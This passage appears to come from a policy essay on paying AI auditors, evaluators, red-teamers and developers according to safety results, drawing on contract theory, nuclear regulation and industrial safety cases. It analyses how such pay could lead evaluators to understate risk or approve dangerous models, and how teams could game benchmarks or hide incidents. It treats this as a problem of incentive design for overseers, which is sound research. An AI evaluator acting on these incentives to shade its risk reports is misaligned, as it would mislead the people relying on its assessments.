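| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Barred | Probably barred | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Barred | Probably barred | Not mentioned, but may count as a financial interest |

These are interpretations of the texts, and a court might disagree. If they are right, the rules come closest to allowing a fee that depends only on the outcome, which mainly rewards an auditor for choosing safe clients. Even that fee may be illegal in Illinois, because an auditor whose pay fell after an accident at a developer would arguably have a financial interest in that developer. The Act's definitions do not include "financial interest".

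The Illinois audit is also a poor fit for payment by outcome. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, for instance by following its own published safety framework. A developer could comply fully and still have a serious accident the next year, which would not prove the auditor wrong. The Act relies on disclosure instead. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

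The rules may leave more room for results-based pay if someone other than the developer pays the auditor. The payment clause in SB 315 restricts only the developer, and the US accounting rules concern fees from a client. A developer could perhaps pay a flat sum into a pool, as in Gujarat, and the pool's administrator could then pay auditors according to the results of back-checks. The developer would still have to "retain" the auditor, so the scheme might need new legislation. Europe's Article 37 leaves less room because it restricts the fees an auditor may work for without mentioning who pays them.

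Such bans make sense because an audited company that writes the contract can disguise a reward for a friendly verdict as a reward for accuracy, for example by tying payment to an outcome that almost always looks good. The risk is much smaller when someone with no stake in the verdict sets the terms.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes a system of outside audits for the leading developers, also concentrates on the link between auditor and client. It recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms. It also calls for urgent research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The first two changes in Gujarat addressed the same dependence, before any auditors there were paid for accuracy.

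## Would symmetric pay make AI evaluators and red-teamers look harder?

Symmetric pay will make an evaluator look harder only if doing so raises the evaluator's expected pay. Legal bars aside, a public fund could hire an evaluator to decide whether a developer may release a new model, then adjust the fee after seeing whether a serious incident follows within a year. The verdict and the outcome can combine in four ways, but the fund sees only two of them.

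| Verdict | Incident within a year | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Visible: the evaluator missed a danger, or was unlucky | Visible: the evaluator was right, or was lucky |
| Do not release | Never visible | Never visible |

If the developer follows a verdict against release, nobody can check whether the caution was warranted, so the fund has to set the fee based on the verdict alone.

Suppose nine in ten models carry a 0.1% risk of an incident and one in ten carries a 9.1% risk, so the average risk is 1%. An evaluator can tell them apart only by investigating. The fund pays the evaluator 110 if a released model gets through the year without an incident and 90 if it doesn't, which is symmetric around 100. Approving a low-risk model then earns 109.98 on average, and approving a high-risk one earns 108.18. If blocking a model earns the base fee of 100, the evaluator earns the most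 by approving everything, including models it knows are dangerous. If blocking earns 110, it earns the most by blocking everything. Honest verdicts earn the most only when the fee for blocking is between 108.18 and 109.98.

Even inside that gap, the evaluator has little reason to investigate. With a fee of 109 for blocking, an evaluator that investigates every model earns 109.88 on average, before costs, and one that approves every model without investigating earns 109.80. Investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than a thousandth of the fee.

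*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a rule for paying any agent that can either work or not: pay only for the event whose probability rises by the largest proportion when the agent works. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh found the same rule for rating agencies. Here that event is a verdict against release, since a careful evaluator blocks one model in ten and an evaluator that approves everything blocks none. But the rule doesn't help much, because an evaluator can also write "do not release" without doing any work.

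### Could the fund release some blocked models at random?

Research on decision markets offers a mathematical remedy for unseen outcomes. In these markets, experts forecast the result of each possible action, and the payer then chooses an action based on the forecasts. Each expert earns money for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the action that the payer takes.

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast was already right and nobody will see how solar would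 have done. The expert does better by also claiming that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, and the expert collects a reward for improving the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts say. In their proof, two experts disagree only about an action that the payer will never take. Any given forecast would earn both experts the same amount on average, so the same forecast is best for both, but it can't be honest for both. With a single expert, the payer can sometimes rule out an action, but only for rare forecasts.

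To keep the incentives right, the payer divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the fund released one in a hundred of the models that its evaluators wanted to block, it would have to multiply the payments for those releases by a hundred. Out of every thousand high-risk models that evaluators wanted to block, it would release ten and cause about one incident.

I can't see a government accepting this, and it shouldn't.

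The people hurt in an incident would have no part in the contract, and the only purpose of the release would be to check an evaluator's work. A smaller chance of release would cause fewer incidents but make tests rarer and payments larger. The threat of release may also not be credible, because people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*).

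Other remedies avoid random releases. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on an observable proxy for the consequences. An AI evaluator could forecast what a second team will find when it tests the same model in a sealed environment, and the forecast could be scored whether or not the developer later releases the model. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, and it works only to the extent that the second team's tests reflect real danger.

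Hudson's own remedy is to score two or more forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. An evaluator then gains nothing by steering the payer towards a more predictable decision, because its rivals' scores would rise too. But the main proof assumes that every forecaster already knows the true probabilities, so it leaves out the effort of finding them. In the basic version, the payer believes the most favourable forecast for each action, so a model would be released if either of two evaluators called it safe. Hudson shows that averaging two forecasts can also work, and a safety regulator would probably prefer that.

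Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert what to do and paying that expert a share of the result. Suppose a year of safe use is worth $100 million to society and an incident costs $5 billion. Releasing a high-risk model then loses $364 million on average. If one model in ten is high-risk, finding and blocking those models saves about $36 million per model examined, so a share of 0.55% would just cover the cost of a $200,000 investigation. The scheme can also handle blocked models, because their result is zero by definition.

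This share is the simplest form of symmetric pay, but limited liability undermines it. An incident would cost the evaluator $27.5 million. If its losses were capped at $1 million, the evaluator would earn about $409,000 on average by approving a model it knew was high-risk. The fund would also have to put a price on harm, and setting that price too low would make the evaluator too lenient.

An evaluator should also commit to its verdict before anyone decides on the release. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asked whether an outsider could tell if a decision-maker or an adviser was better informed. In the case closest to AI release, the decision-maker chooses between a safe option with a known result and a risky one. A simple scoring test can identify the better-informed person if the adviser speaks first, but no scoring test can if the decision-maker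 chooses first, because an adviser who knows that the safe choice was a mistake cannot prove it.

Even then, such a test can have a harmful side effect. A decision-maker who cares only about winning the test will take the risky option whenever the adviser is wrong, including when the adviser has wrongly called that option good. A regulator competing with an evaluator in this way would release a model it knew to be dangerous in order to show that the evaluator had missed the danger.

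### Paying for catches or for the absence of misses

A government could instead pay auditors for detecting unsafe practices at AI companies. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled two ways to do this when the government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. Under bounty incentives, it pays an auditor only for catching an unsafe company. Under vigilant incentives, it pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers the auditor missed an unsafe company. The published version (Bova et al., 2024) renamed bounty incentives "Adversarial Incentives".

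The government sets the scheme. Each auditor then decides whether to invest in good tools and staff, and the companies see that choice before they decide how safely to work. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it faces a good auditor. In the main simulations, a good auditor detects 60% of unsafe companies and earns 1 less than a poor one, which detects none. The government's payment is 1.2. Those values give the following net pay:

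| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because, as the last row shows, companies behave safely once a good auditor arrives, which leaves the auditor nobody to catch. The auditor then earns −1 and would do better by investing less, after which the companies would become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't solve this. With a bounty of 5, a good auditor would earn 2 if companies were always unsafe, but still −1 once they responded to being watched.

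Vigilant incentives pay auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. When companies respond to auditor quality, a good auditor keeps the payment and a poor one loses it. The scheme works less well when companies don't respond. If companies are always safe, poor auditors earn more than good ones, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return. If companies are always unsafe, even good auditors miss too many unsafe companies and lose money. In the simulations, many but not all auditors invested when society most needed them to.

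Vigilant incentives are already a form of symmetric pay, because a payment of 1.2 that falls to zero after a miss is the same as a base of 0.6 that rises or falls by 0.6. But a bounty of 1.2 is also symmetric, since it equals a base of 0.6 that rises by 0.6 with a catch and falls by 0.6 without one. Any contract with only two possible payments can be described as symmetric around their midpoint, so symmetry doesn't explain why vigilant incentives work and the bounty fails. They differ in that the bounty pays only after a catch, while vigilant incentives pay unless there is a miss.

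Vigilant incentives depend on the government being able to discover misses by other means, which Bova and colleagues assume it can. If it discovered only some misses, a poor auditor would keep the payment when a miss went undiscovered, so the payment would have to be larger. In the last row of the table, the payment must exceed 1 if the government discovers every miss and 10 if it discovers one in ten. If the government learned of a miss only through an incident, and incidents followed 9.1% of misses, the payment would have to be about 11 times the extra cost of good auditing.

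The model is theoretical, its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tried either scheme on AI auditors. Its central assumption, that companies can see how good their auditor is, seems plausible for AI developers, who work closely with their evaluators. Bova et al. also object that bounties might lead auditors to fake or exaggerate findings when companies are behaving well.

### Paying for a probability

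A verdict of "release" covers both a risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in fifty. The fund could ask for the probability itself, p, and pay

a − b(p − y)²

where y is 1 if an incident happens and 0 if it doesn't, a is the highest possible payment, and b sets the size of the penalty. This is a proper scoring rule, so honesty maximises expected pay. If the evaluator believes that the risk is q, its expected penalty is b × [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²], which is lowest when it reports p = q.

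Assume for now that developers release every model, so that the fund always sees the outcome. An evaluator that doesn't investigate should report the average risk of 1%, and its expected penalty is

b × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099b

An evaluator that investigates reports 0.1% for nine models in ten and 9.1% for the tenth, and its expected penalty is

b × [0.9 × (0.001 × 0.999) + 0.1 × (0.091 × 0.909)] = 0.009171b

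Learning which kind of model it has therefore raises the evaluator's expected pay by 0.000729b. The gain is positive because, as *Informational Substitutes* (2017) explains, proper scoring rules make an honest forecaster's expected score a convex function of its belief, meaning that the curve never bends downwards. Replacing a belief of 1% with a mixture of 0.1% and 9.1% moves the expected score onto the straight line between the curve's points at those two beliefs, which lies above the curve at 1%.

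The gain is tiny, however, because both kinds of model usually get through the year without an incident. With b at $1 million, the gain is $729. For the gain to cover the cost of a $200,000 investigation, b must be about $274 million. If the evaluator can never owe money, a must be about as large, and the fund would pay more than $270 million on average for $200,000 of work.

The fund can make this bill much smaller by using a standing forecast of 1% as a benchmark. It would pay the evaluator a base fee, plus or minus the difference between the evaluator's penalty and the benchmark's. The evaluator's report doesn't affect the benchmark's penalty, so the incentives stay the same. This is the closest equivalent to a fulcrum fee for a forecaster, with the average risk replacing the share index.

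The fund could also use the logarithmic rule, which *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) lists among the more popular proper rules. It pays a + b × ln(r), where r is the probability the evaluator gave to what happened. This rule rewards distinctions between small probabilities more strongly. Learning the kind of model is worth 0.0184b, so b needs to be only about $10.9 million. The table shows pay relative to the base fee when each rule pays just enough to cover the cost of the investigation.

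| Forecast and outcome | Squared rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, no incident | +$27,000 | +$98,000 |
| 0.1%, incident | −$4.9 million | −$25.0 million |
| 9.1%, no incident | −$2.2 million | −$0.9 million |
| 9.1%, incident | +$42.2 million | +$24.0 million |

The logarithmic rule's penalty is unlimited. An evaluator that put the risk at one in a million would lose about $100 million after an incident, and one that put it at zero would owe an infinite sum. Chen and colleagues leave the rule out of their formal definition for this reason. Under the squared rule, an evaluator that called a model safe could lose at most about $5.5 million. That is still more than the largest grant Open Philanthropy expected to make in its 2025 call for proposals.

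Under either rule, an evaluator that correctly identifies a high-risk model loses money 91% of the time. It gains most when the model causes harm, which makes the payment awkward for a public fund. A small nonprofit might go bankrupt before one of its warnings came true, so it would be tempted to report risks closer to the average.

A cap on gains would make this worse. Suppose the fund limits gains under the squared rule to $4.9 million, to match the loss when a model rated at 0.1% has an incident. An evaluator that believes the risk is 9.1% then does best by reporting 1.9%, because any higher forecast increases the penalty for a false alarm without increasing the reward for a correct one. The investigation costs the evaluator $200,000 but is then worth only about $58,000 to it. Fund advisers' contracts need a cap and floor to be workable, but here the same limits would give evaluators an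 incentive to understate risk.

The payment rule is proper when the fund sees every outcome, but blocking releases brings back the incentive to lie from the wind power example and can reward an evaluator for letting a dangerous model out. Suppose the fund removes the cap, blocks every model with a forecast above 5%, and pays the base fee for blocked models. An evaluator that believes the risk is 9.1% earns only the base fee if it says so. If it reports 5% instead, the developer releases the model and the evaluator expects to earn $1.3 million above the base fee.

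Pressure from clients could also outweigh a small scoring payment. With b at $1 million, an evaluator that lowers its honest forecast from 9.1% to 5% loses only $1,681 on average, even if the fund sees every outcome. A developer's repeat business is surely worth more than that. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier to compensate experts for whatever they lose when the payer makes a decision they dislike. But the fund would need to know how much business an evaluator loses by giving a critical forecast, and evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate the loss.

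### Red-teamers

Red-teamers are easier to pay by results, because they can demonstrate a flaw before release. The fund doesn't have to wait a year or put anyone at risk to find out whether they were right. Bug bounties already work this way, such as the programme OpenAI announced in 2023 on the platform Bugcrowd. According to Bova et al., studies have found that such programmes consistently find vulnerabilities for about the cost of a few extra software engineers.

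Bova et al. don't think their warning about bounty incentives applies to these programmes. The companies run them voluntarily and mostly pay only for the repair, so they have little reason to hide flaws. That would change if a regulator punished companies for what bounty hunters found. Bova et al. also doubt that bounties can replace audits, since hunters may miss problems built into a system's design and don't set out to show that a company complies with its obligations.

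But with bounties, as with the scheme in the model, the expected reward for searching shrinks as the system improves. If an attempt takes $2,000 of a hunter's time and has a 20% chance of earning $20,000, it is worth $4,000 on average. After the company fixes the easy flaws and the chance falls to 5%, the attempt is worth $1,000, less than the time it takes, and the hunter stops. The company would have to raise the bounty above $40,000 to keep anyone looking for the flaws hardest to find.

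A penalty for invalid reports would discourage hunters from submitting junk, which takes the company time to check. But a fully symmetric penalty would be too large. If a valid report earned $20,000 and an invalid one cost $20,000, a hunter would not report any flaw that seemed less than 50% likely to count. The company would want to hear much weaker suspicions about a flaw that might help someone make a weapon. A penalty of $1,000 would lower the threshold to about 5% and still deter reports that the hunter hadn't checked.

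Penalties for missed flaws are harder to arrange. In an open programme, a hunter who searches and finds nothing need not tell anyone, so the company cannot know whom to charge. It could charge only a team it had hired, and only if someone later discovered the flaw. To learn sooner whether the team misses flaws, the company could plant some in a test version of the system and count how many the team finds, though a team may be better at finding planted flaws than real ones.

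Another option is to hire two teams that don't communicate. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has then found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so roughly five remain. The company can also see which flaws each team missed that the other found. The estimate will be too low if the teams use similar methods, because they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

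With a measure like this, a company could pay a hired team a symmetric fee, such as a base of $100,000 that rises or falls with the share of known flaws the team finds. Few independent bounty hunters could accept such terms, because they already risk working unpaid and many could not afford to owe money as well. Bova et al. raise the same concern about vigilant incentives, noting that it would be odd for an auditor's whole business to depend on never missing anything. Large security firms that can cover a year of losses would be the most likely to accept, so a company that replaced its open bounty with a symmetric contract would lose many of the outsiders whose unusual methods make a bounty useful.

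## Could symmetric pay change what AI developers do?

The developer creates the risks that evaluators judge, and it usually earns more the sooner it releases a model. A safety payment to the firm therefore has to compete with the revenue from an early release, and a payment to the firm's staff has to compete with the value of their shares.

### What would it take to delay a release?

Suppose a developer could release a model today or spend another month on safety work. Waiting costs R in lost profit and lowers the chance of a serious incident by d. Under a symmetric contract, the firm receives s if the year passes without an incident and pays s if there is one, so waiting raises its expected pay by 2sd. An incident would also cost the firm some amount L without any contract, through lawsuits and lost customers. A firm that cares only about money waits if

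(L + 2s) × d > R

If L × d is greater than R, the firm would wait even without the contract. The contract changes the decision only when L × d is less than R and the payment makes up the difference.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic disclosed revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a month. Suppose a new model would raise such a developer's revenue by 10%, and half of the increase would be spent on running the model. A month's delay would then cost the developer about $184 million. The table shows how large s must be for three kinds of incident, using invented risks and losses.

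| Incident | Risk if released now | Risk after a month | Firm's own loss (L) | Payment needed each way (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2% | 1% | $5 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Moderate | 10% | 5% | $500 million | $1.6 billion |
| Minor | 30% | 10% | $50 million | $440 million |

A payment of $100 million each way would be enormous for an evaluator, but in the first row it adds only $2 million to the value of the month's safety work for this developer. The contract raises the most the firm would spend to cut the risk by one percentage point from $50 million to $52 million, and the extra $2 million would cover about eight more hours of delay.

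If the payments were equal in both directions, the payer would also owe the developer $6.7 billion in almost every year. The payer could recover most of this by charging developers a fee to join, because a developer's decision depends only on the gap between the two payments. Collecting from a developer after an incident would be harder, since few firms could pay $6.7 billion.

Waiting also costs a developer much less when its rivals wait too, because a developer that waits alone may lose customers for good. If a contract covering every developer cut the cost of a month's delay to $80 million, the payment needed in the first row would fall from $6.7 billion to $1.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's registration for its share sale indicates it will not slow frontier development on its own. A contract with one company would therefore have to overcome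 competitive pressure that a contract covering every developer could ease.

Developers might care about more than money. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose. But Lévesque compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have quite different legal structures, and concluded that all three settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. If that is right, the inequality above fairly approximates how they would decide.

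### Rewarding safety work instead

A government could pay for safety work without waiting for outcomes. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and prizes, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed where they spent additional money. Arbel thinks AI safety has a similar problem, and notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured but left the team with 1% to 2%.

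A credit like this could influence a research director choosing between two projects, even if far too small to change a release date. The main difficulty is distinguishing safety research from work that makes models more capable, because many safety benchmarks improve as models get better at everything. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a developer could collect the credit without diverting anything, by describing work it was going to do anyway as safety research.

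Arbel also suggests a tax credit, perhaps 10% of the price, for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate. This could be large enough to affect a developer's decision about a release. If all of the sales in the example above qualified, the credit would be worth about $370 million a month, twice the cost of a month's delay, although customers would keep part of it. It would also cost the government over $4 billion a year for one developer, which is hard to reconcile with Arbel's description of the measures as low-cost. Because the credit depends on a certificate, developers would have a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier.

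### Shares and the people who judge risk

People inside the firm decide when to release a model, and their own pay may influence them more than what the firm is paid. Their equity would probably lose value if the firm stopped releasing models, and the staff who test models and advise on their safety hold equity too. An internal evaluator with $3 million in shares would lose $600,000 if a warning delayed a major launch and the share price fell by a fifth.

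Paying internal evaluators in cash would remove much of this conflict. Replacing $600,000 a year in shares for each of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic already offers base salaries of more than $400,000. Deciding whom the rule covers would be harder. The people who run the tests may have less influence over a release than the managers who interpret the results or the executives who make the final decision. Researchers might refuse to join a risk team if it meant giving up future shares. Evaluators paid in cash would still want to keep their jobs, so some of the conflict would remain.

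The main argument for leaving evaluators with shares is that colleagues may take a warning more seriously when they know that the person asking for a delay will lose money by it. Evaluators with the same pay as everyone else may also seem less like outsiders.

But the shares that make these warnings credible also discourage evaluators from giving them. Suppose 10 of 100 planned releases are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash warn about 9 of the dangerous releases and, by mistake, 18 of the safe ones, so a third of their warnings are right. Evaluators with shares warn only when they are nearly certain, about 4 dangerous releases and 1 safe one. 80% of their warnings are right, but they stay silent about 6 dangerous releases instead of 1. Paying in shares is worthwhile only if executives would ignore warnings from evaluators paid in cash. A company that commits in advance to delay a release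 whenever a test result crosses a set line has less need for warnings that cost the evaluator money, and more need for evaluators with no reason to keep quiet.

A recent resignation shows why a costly warning can be persuasive. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over concerns about AI safety after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His post announcing the decision had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. The signal was imperfect because he still held shares in OpenAI, his former employer. A warning about the whole industry could lower the value of those shares, but one that damaged only Anthropic might raise it. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so his sacrifice was evidence of sincere worry about the future, not of any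 particular failure.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the company's board and is intended to consist of "financially disinterested trustees." The Future of Life Institute (2026) also notes that the trustees have no financial stake in the company. The arrangement is a precedent for paying people who oversee risk without giving them shares, but its strength is uncertain because, as Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees, who do have shares, can together overrule the trust.

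### Do any leading developers pay for safety?

No leading AI developer appears to have published a scheme that ties pay to AI safety results, whether symmetric or not. The restricted shares that Anthropic awarded to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, instead pay out in quarterly instalments after the company goes public, provided that they still work there, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*.

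Each of them also earns a $1.4 million salary and holds a stake that would be worth about $30 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. A contract that raised or cut their salaries by half according to safety results would put $700,000 of each salary at risk. A 1% fall in the share price would cost each of them $300 million, over 400 times as much. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, although the pledges aren't legally binding. Even if they counted only the remaining fifth as their own, the 1% fall would cost each of them $60 million. Safety results would have to affect the shares themselves to make a noticeable difference to the founders' wealth.

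Companies can attach unusual conditions to shares. Gerut describes two awards to Elon Musk by SpaceX, which also develops AI. Both depend on the company's market value, but one also requires a human colony on Mars and the other requires data centres in space. A board could presumably also make share awards depend on safety incidents.

Microsoft comes closest, but its scheme covers cybersecurity rather than AI safety. After state-backed hackers broke into the company's systems, its president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee in June 2024 that a third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on the board's assessment of that person's cybersecurity work, starting in July. The directors use their own judgment rather than a formula based on the number of breaches.

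The amounts are small relative to total pay. For Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, the individual part has been 30% of a target cash bonus of about $7.5 million, and the security share of that part is about $750,000. The board can pay anything from zero to twice the target, so this part of the bonus is roughly symmetric. But Nadella's total pay was $90.6 million in the latest year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*. Poor security could therefore have reduced his total pay by less than 1%.

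In 2024, before the scheme began, Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it cut the bonus from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. That discretionary cut was about seven times as large as the new scheme's maximum penalty.

### Strong pay for one task can crowd out another

Larger payments would have more influence but could also make safety worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies people who divide their time between tasks, some of which their employer can measure better than others.

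Imagine a safety researcher who can either improve a model's score on a published test of harmful answers or search for dangers that no test covers yet. Pay is

a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

where x₁ is the measured result of the first task, x₂ is the measured result of the second, and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards for each. If an hour of either task is equally tiring, the researcher will divide the hours between them only if the last hour spent on each earns the same. When nobody can measure the search for unknown dangers, b₂ is zero. Any positive b₁ then draws the researcher's hours towards the published test, and a researcher who cares only about pay stops searching altogether.

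If the employer badly needs both tasks, the best choice may be to set b₁ to zero as well and pay a flat salary, even though a flat salary looks like a weak incentive when there is only one task. People usually do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, and a researcher with no financial reason to favour either task may do both.

Making the pay symmetric doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty for scoring below the target gives the researcher as strong an incentive to focus on the test as a bonus for scoring above the target. In one respect a symmetric contract is worse, because a bonus-only contract stops creating this incentive once the researcher is too far below the target to hope to reach it.

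Holmström and Milgrom found that a firm can keep some strong incentives by giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could pay one team according to how quickly it fixes known flaws and pay another team a plain salary to look for new ones. This is easier to do with individual staff than with the whole firm, because a safety payment to the developer would reward whatever the contract measured, and managers would then have a reason to move people from finding new flaws to fixing known ones.

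### What nuclear regulators worried about

Nuclear power was an early case where this problem could arise. By 1990 many US states were adjusting electricity companies' income according to how well their nuclear plants ran. The usual measure was the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it could generate by running at full power all the time. Better maintenance raises this figure, but so does keeping a reactor running when it should be shut down for repairs.

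In July 1991, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactor safety, published a policy statement setting out its concerns about economic performance incentives. *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), the text that staff sent to the commissioners that May, identified sharp thresholds and short measuring periods as the main concerns. Under a sharp threshold, a company that narrowly missed its target might have to pay most or all of the cost of replacement electricity.

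Suppose a plant's owner loses $20 million if the plant runs below 70% of capacity over a year. In December the plant is just above the target, and engineers want a three-day shutdown to inspect a valve. The shutdown would lower the yearly figure by about 0.8 percentage points and could cost the owner the full $20 million. If the owner instead lost $1 million for each point below the target, the shutdown would cost at most $0.8 million. If the state also averaged the results over three years, the cost would be less than $0.3 million.

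The NRC's staff therefore recommended a fairly wide null zone around the target, in which pay would not change, and suggested using rolling averages over three or four years. The SEC had favoured similar terms for fund advisers to limit the role of luck. In a nuclear plant, these terms also reduce the temptation to postpone a repair. An AI developer facing a sharp pay threshold at the end of the year might put off taking a faulty model offline.

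The staff also listed features that states might want to consider, including "equal opportunities for rewards and penalties", targets based on the industry's average, and a rule letting companies save credit from good years to offset bad ones. No safety regulator seems to have come closer to supporting symmetric pay. But the plans rewarded electricity production, and safety benefited only where reliable operation was also safe operation.

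The staff were much warier of paying for safety scores directly. The NRC regularly graded each plant's performance, and some states had considered using the grades to set rewards. The grades were judgments about selected areas of a plant's work, meant to direct attention to its problems. If money depended on them, a company might look for quick ways to raise its grades and neglect slower repairs that would do more for safety. AI developers could do the same if their pay depended on a safety benchmark.

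The evidence behind the policy was thin. The staff believed that the plans had only a small influence on reactor safety at the time, and several electricity companies wanted the NRC to discourage them unless someone could show that they made plants safer. Most state regulators replied that sensible plans did no harm. The policy included no measurement of how the plans affected safety, so it is best read as informed advice about design.

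### Deepwater Horizon and the injury rate

In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing one of the largest oil spills in history. Nine of the dead worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for Transocean executives' cash bonuses, and the company measured it by the rate of recordable injuries and a score for how serious its incidents could have been. Transocean's proxy statement for 2010 called it the company's best year for safety by these measures. The executives received about two-thirds of the maximum for the safety part, and after a public outcry they gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

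The figures could have been accurate. Suppose a company has 200 injuries one year, then 150 ordinary injuries and an explosion that kills 11 people the next. Its total has fallen from 200 to 161, so a bonus based on the total goes up. Common accidents such as falls and crushed fingers make up most of the count, and measures that prevent them may do little to prevent a blowout. A developer paid more when its chatbot gives fewer harmful answers could likewise have its best year on record while missing a far more dangerous failure.

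A board can overrule a formula that gives an absurd result, but only if its directors are willing to. Transocean's directors had withheld executive bonuses for 2009 after four workers died, yet they did not withhold the safety bonus in the year of the worst accident in the company's history.

A second weakness of injury rates is that the people whose pay depends on them often control the reports. *Under-Reporting of Work-Related Disorders in the Workplace* (Pransky et al., 1999) examined three large industrial sites. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous year, but 30% had lost time or had their duties restricted because of one. Some workers feared reprisals, and managers trying to reach a goal of no reported injuries had made reporting harder.

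This is good evidence that official counts can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence that bonuses cause the errors. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), a US Government Accountability Office report, found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentive programmes affect injury reporting, and neither found a link. Several experts nevertheless believed that rewards for low injury rates discourage reports. This is plausible because a worker who reports an injury may cost a whole team its bonus.

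The same doubt applies to some apparent successes. Arbel cites a US government programme that gives a flag and public recognition to workplaces with good safety practices. Its members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but workplaces need low injury rates to join, so the difference does not show that recognition made them safer. Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake, but a workplace can fake a low injury rate by leaving injuries out of its records.

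### Broad measures and protected reports

Pay for safety is more likely to work when it depends on several measures that are hard to improve without making the system safer. An incentive plan for the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts tried to use such measures. A public interest group that helped negotiate the plan told the NRC that it had hired experts to find indicators that covered many of the plant's systems, matched its recurring problems, and encouraged timely maintenance. The group also wanted early signs of trouble. The plan still used the kinds of scores and indicators that worried the NRC, so its broad coverage did not settle the argument.

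California instead chose a 28-year period in its settlement for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The owner took on the financial risk of equipment failures and long shutdowns, so it had a reason to maintain parts that might not fail for a decade. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, but a developer could carry a similar risk across all its models, including the risk that harm from old ones is discovered later.

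Whatever the measure, staff need to gain more from reporting a problem than from hiding it. Suppose each reported incident costs a team $10,000 of its bonus, and a hidden one has a 5% chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding it must then exceed $200,000 for reporting to be the better choice. If reporting promptly costs the team nothing, even a small penalty for hiding is enough. But a contract that ignores self-reported incidents must base pay on results from other sources, such as outside testers or customers.

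Fear of retaliation, as well as pay, can discourage employees from reporting safety problems. The NRC (1996) issued a separate policy on letting nuclear workers raise safety concerns without that fear. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI showed the danger of relying on developers to police themselves. A symmetric safety bonus would be worth little to an employee who expected to be fired for reporting a problem.

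In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (2008), Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared the official injury records of 38 construction contractors with medical claims. Companies where workers thought management took safety seriously left out 47% of the injuries they should have recorded, while companies with a poor safety climate left out 81%. If two such companies each had 100 injuries, the first would report 53 and the second 19, so a bonus for a low official injury rate would go to the company with the poorer safety climate.

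## Which AI outcomes could a payment depend on?

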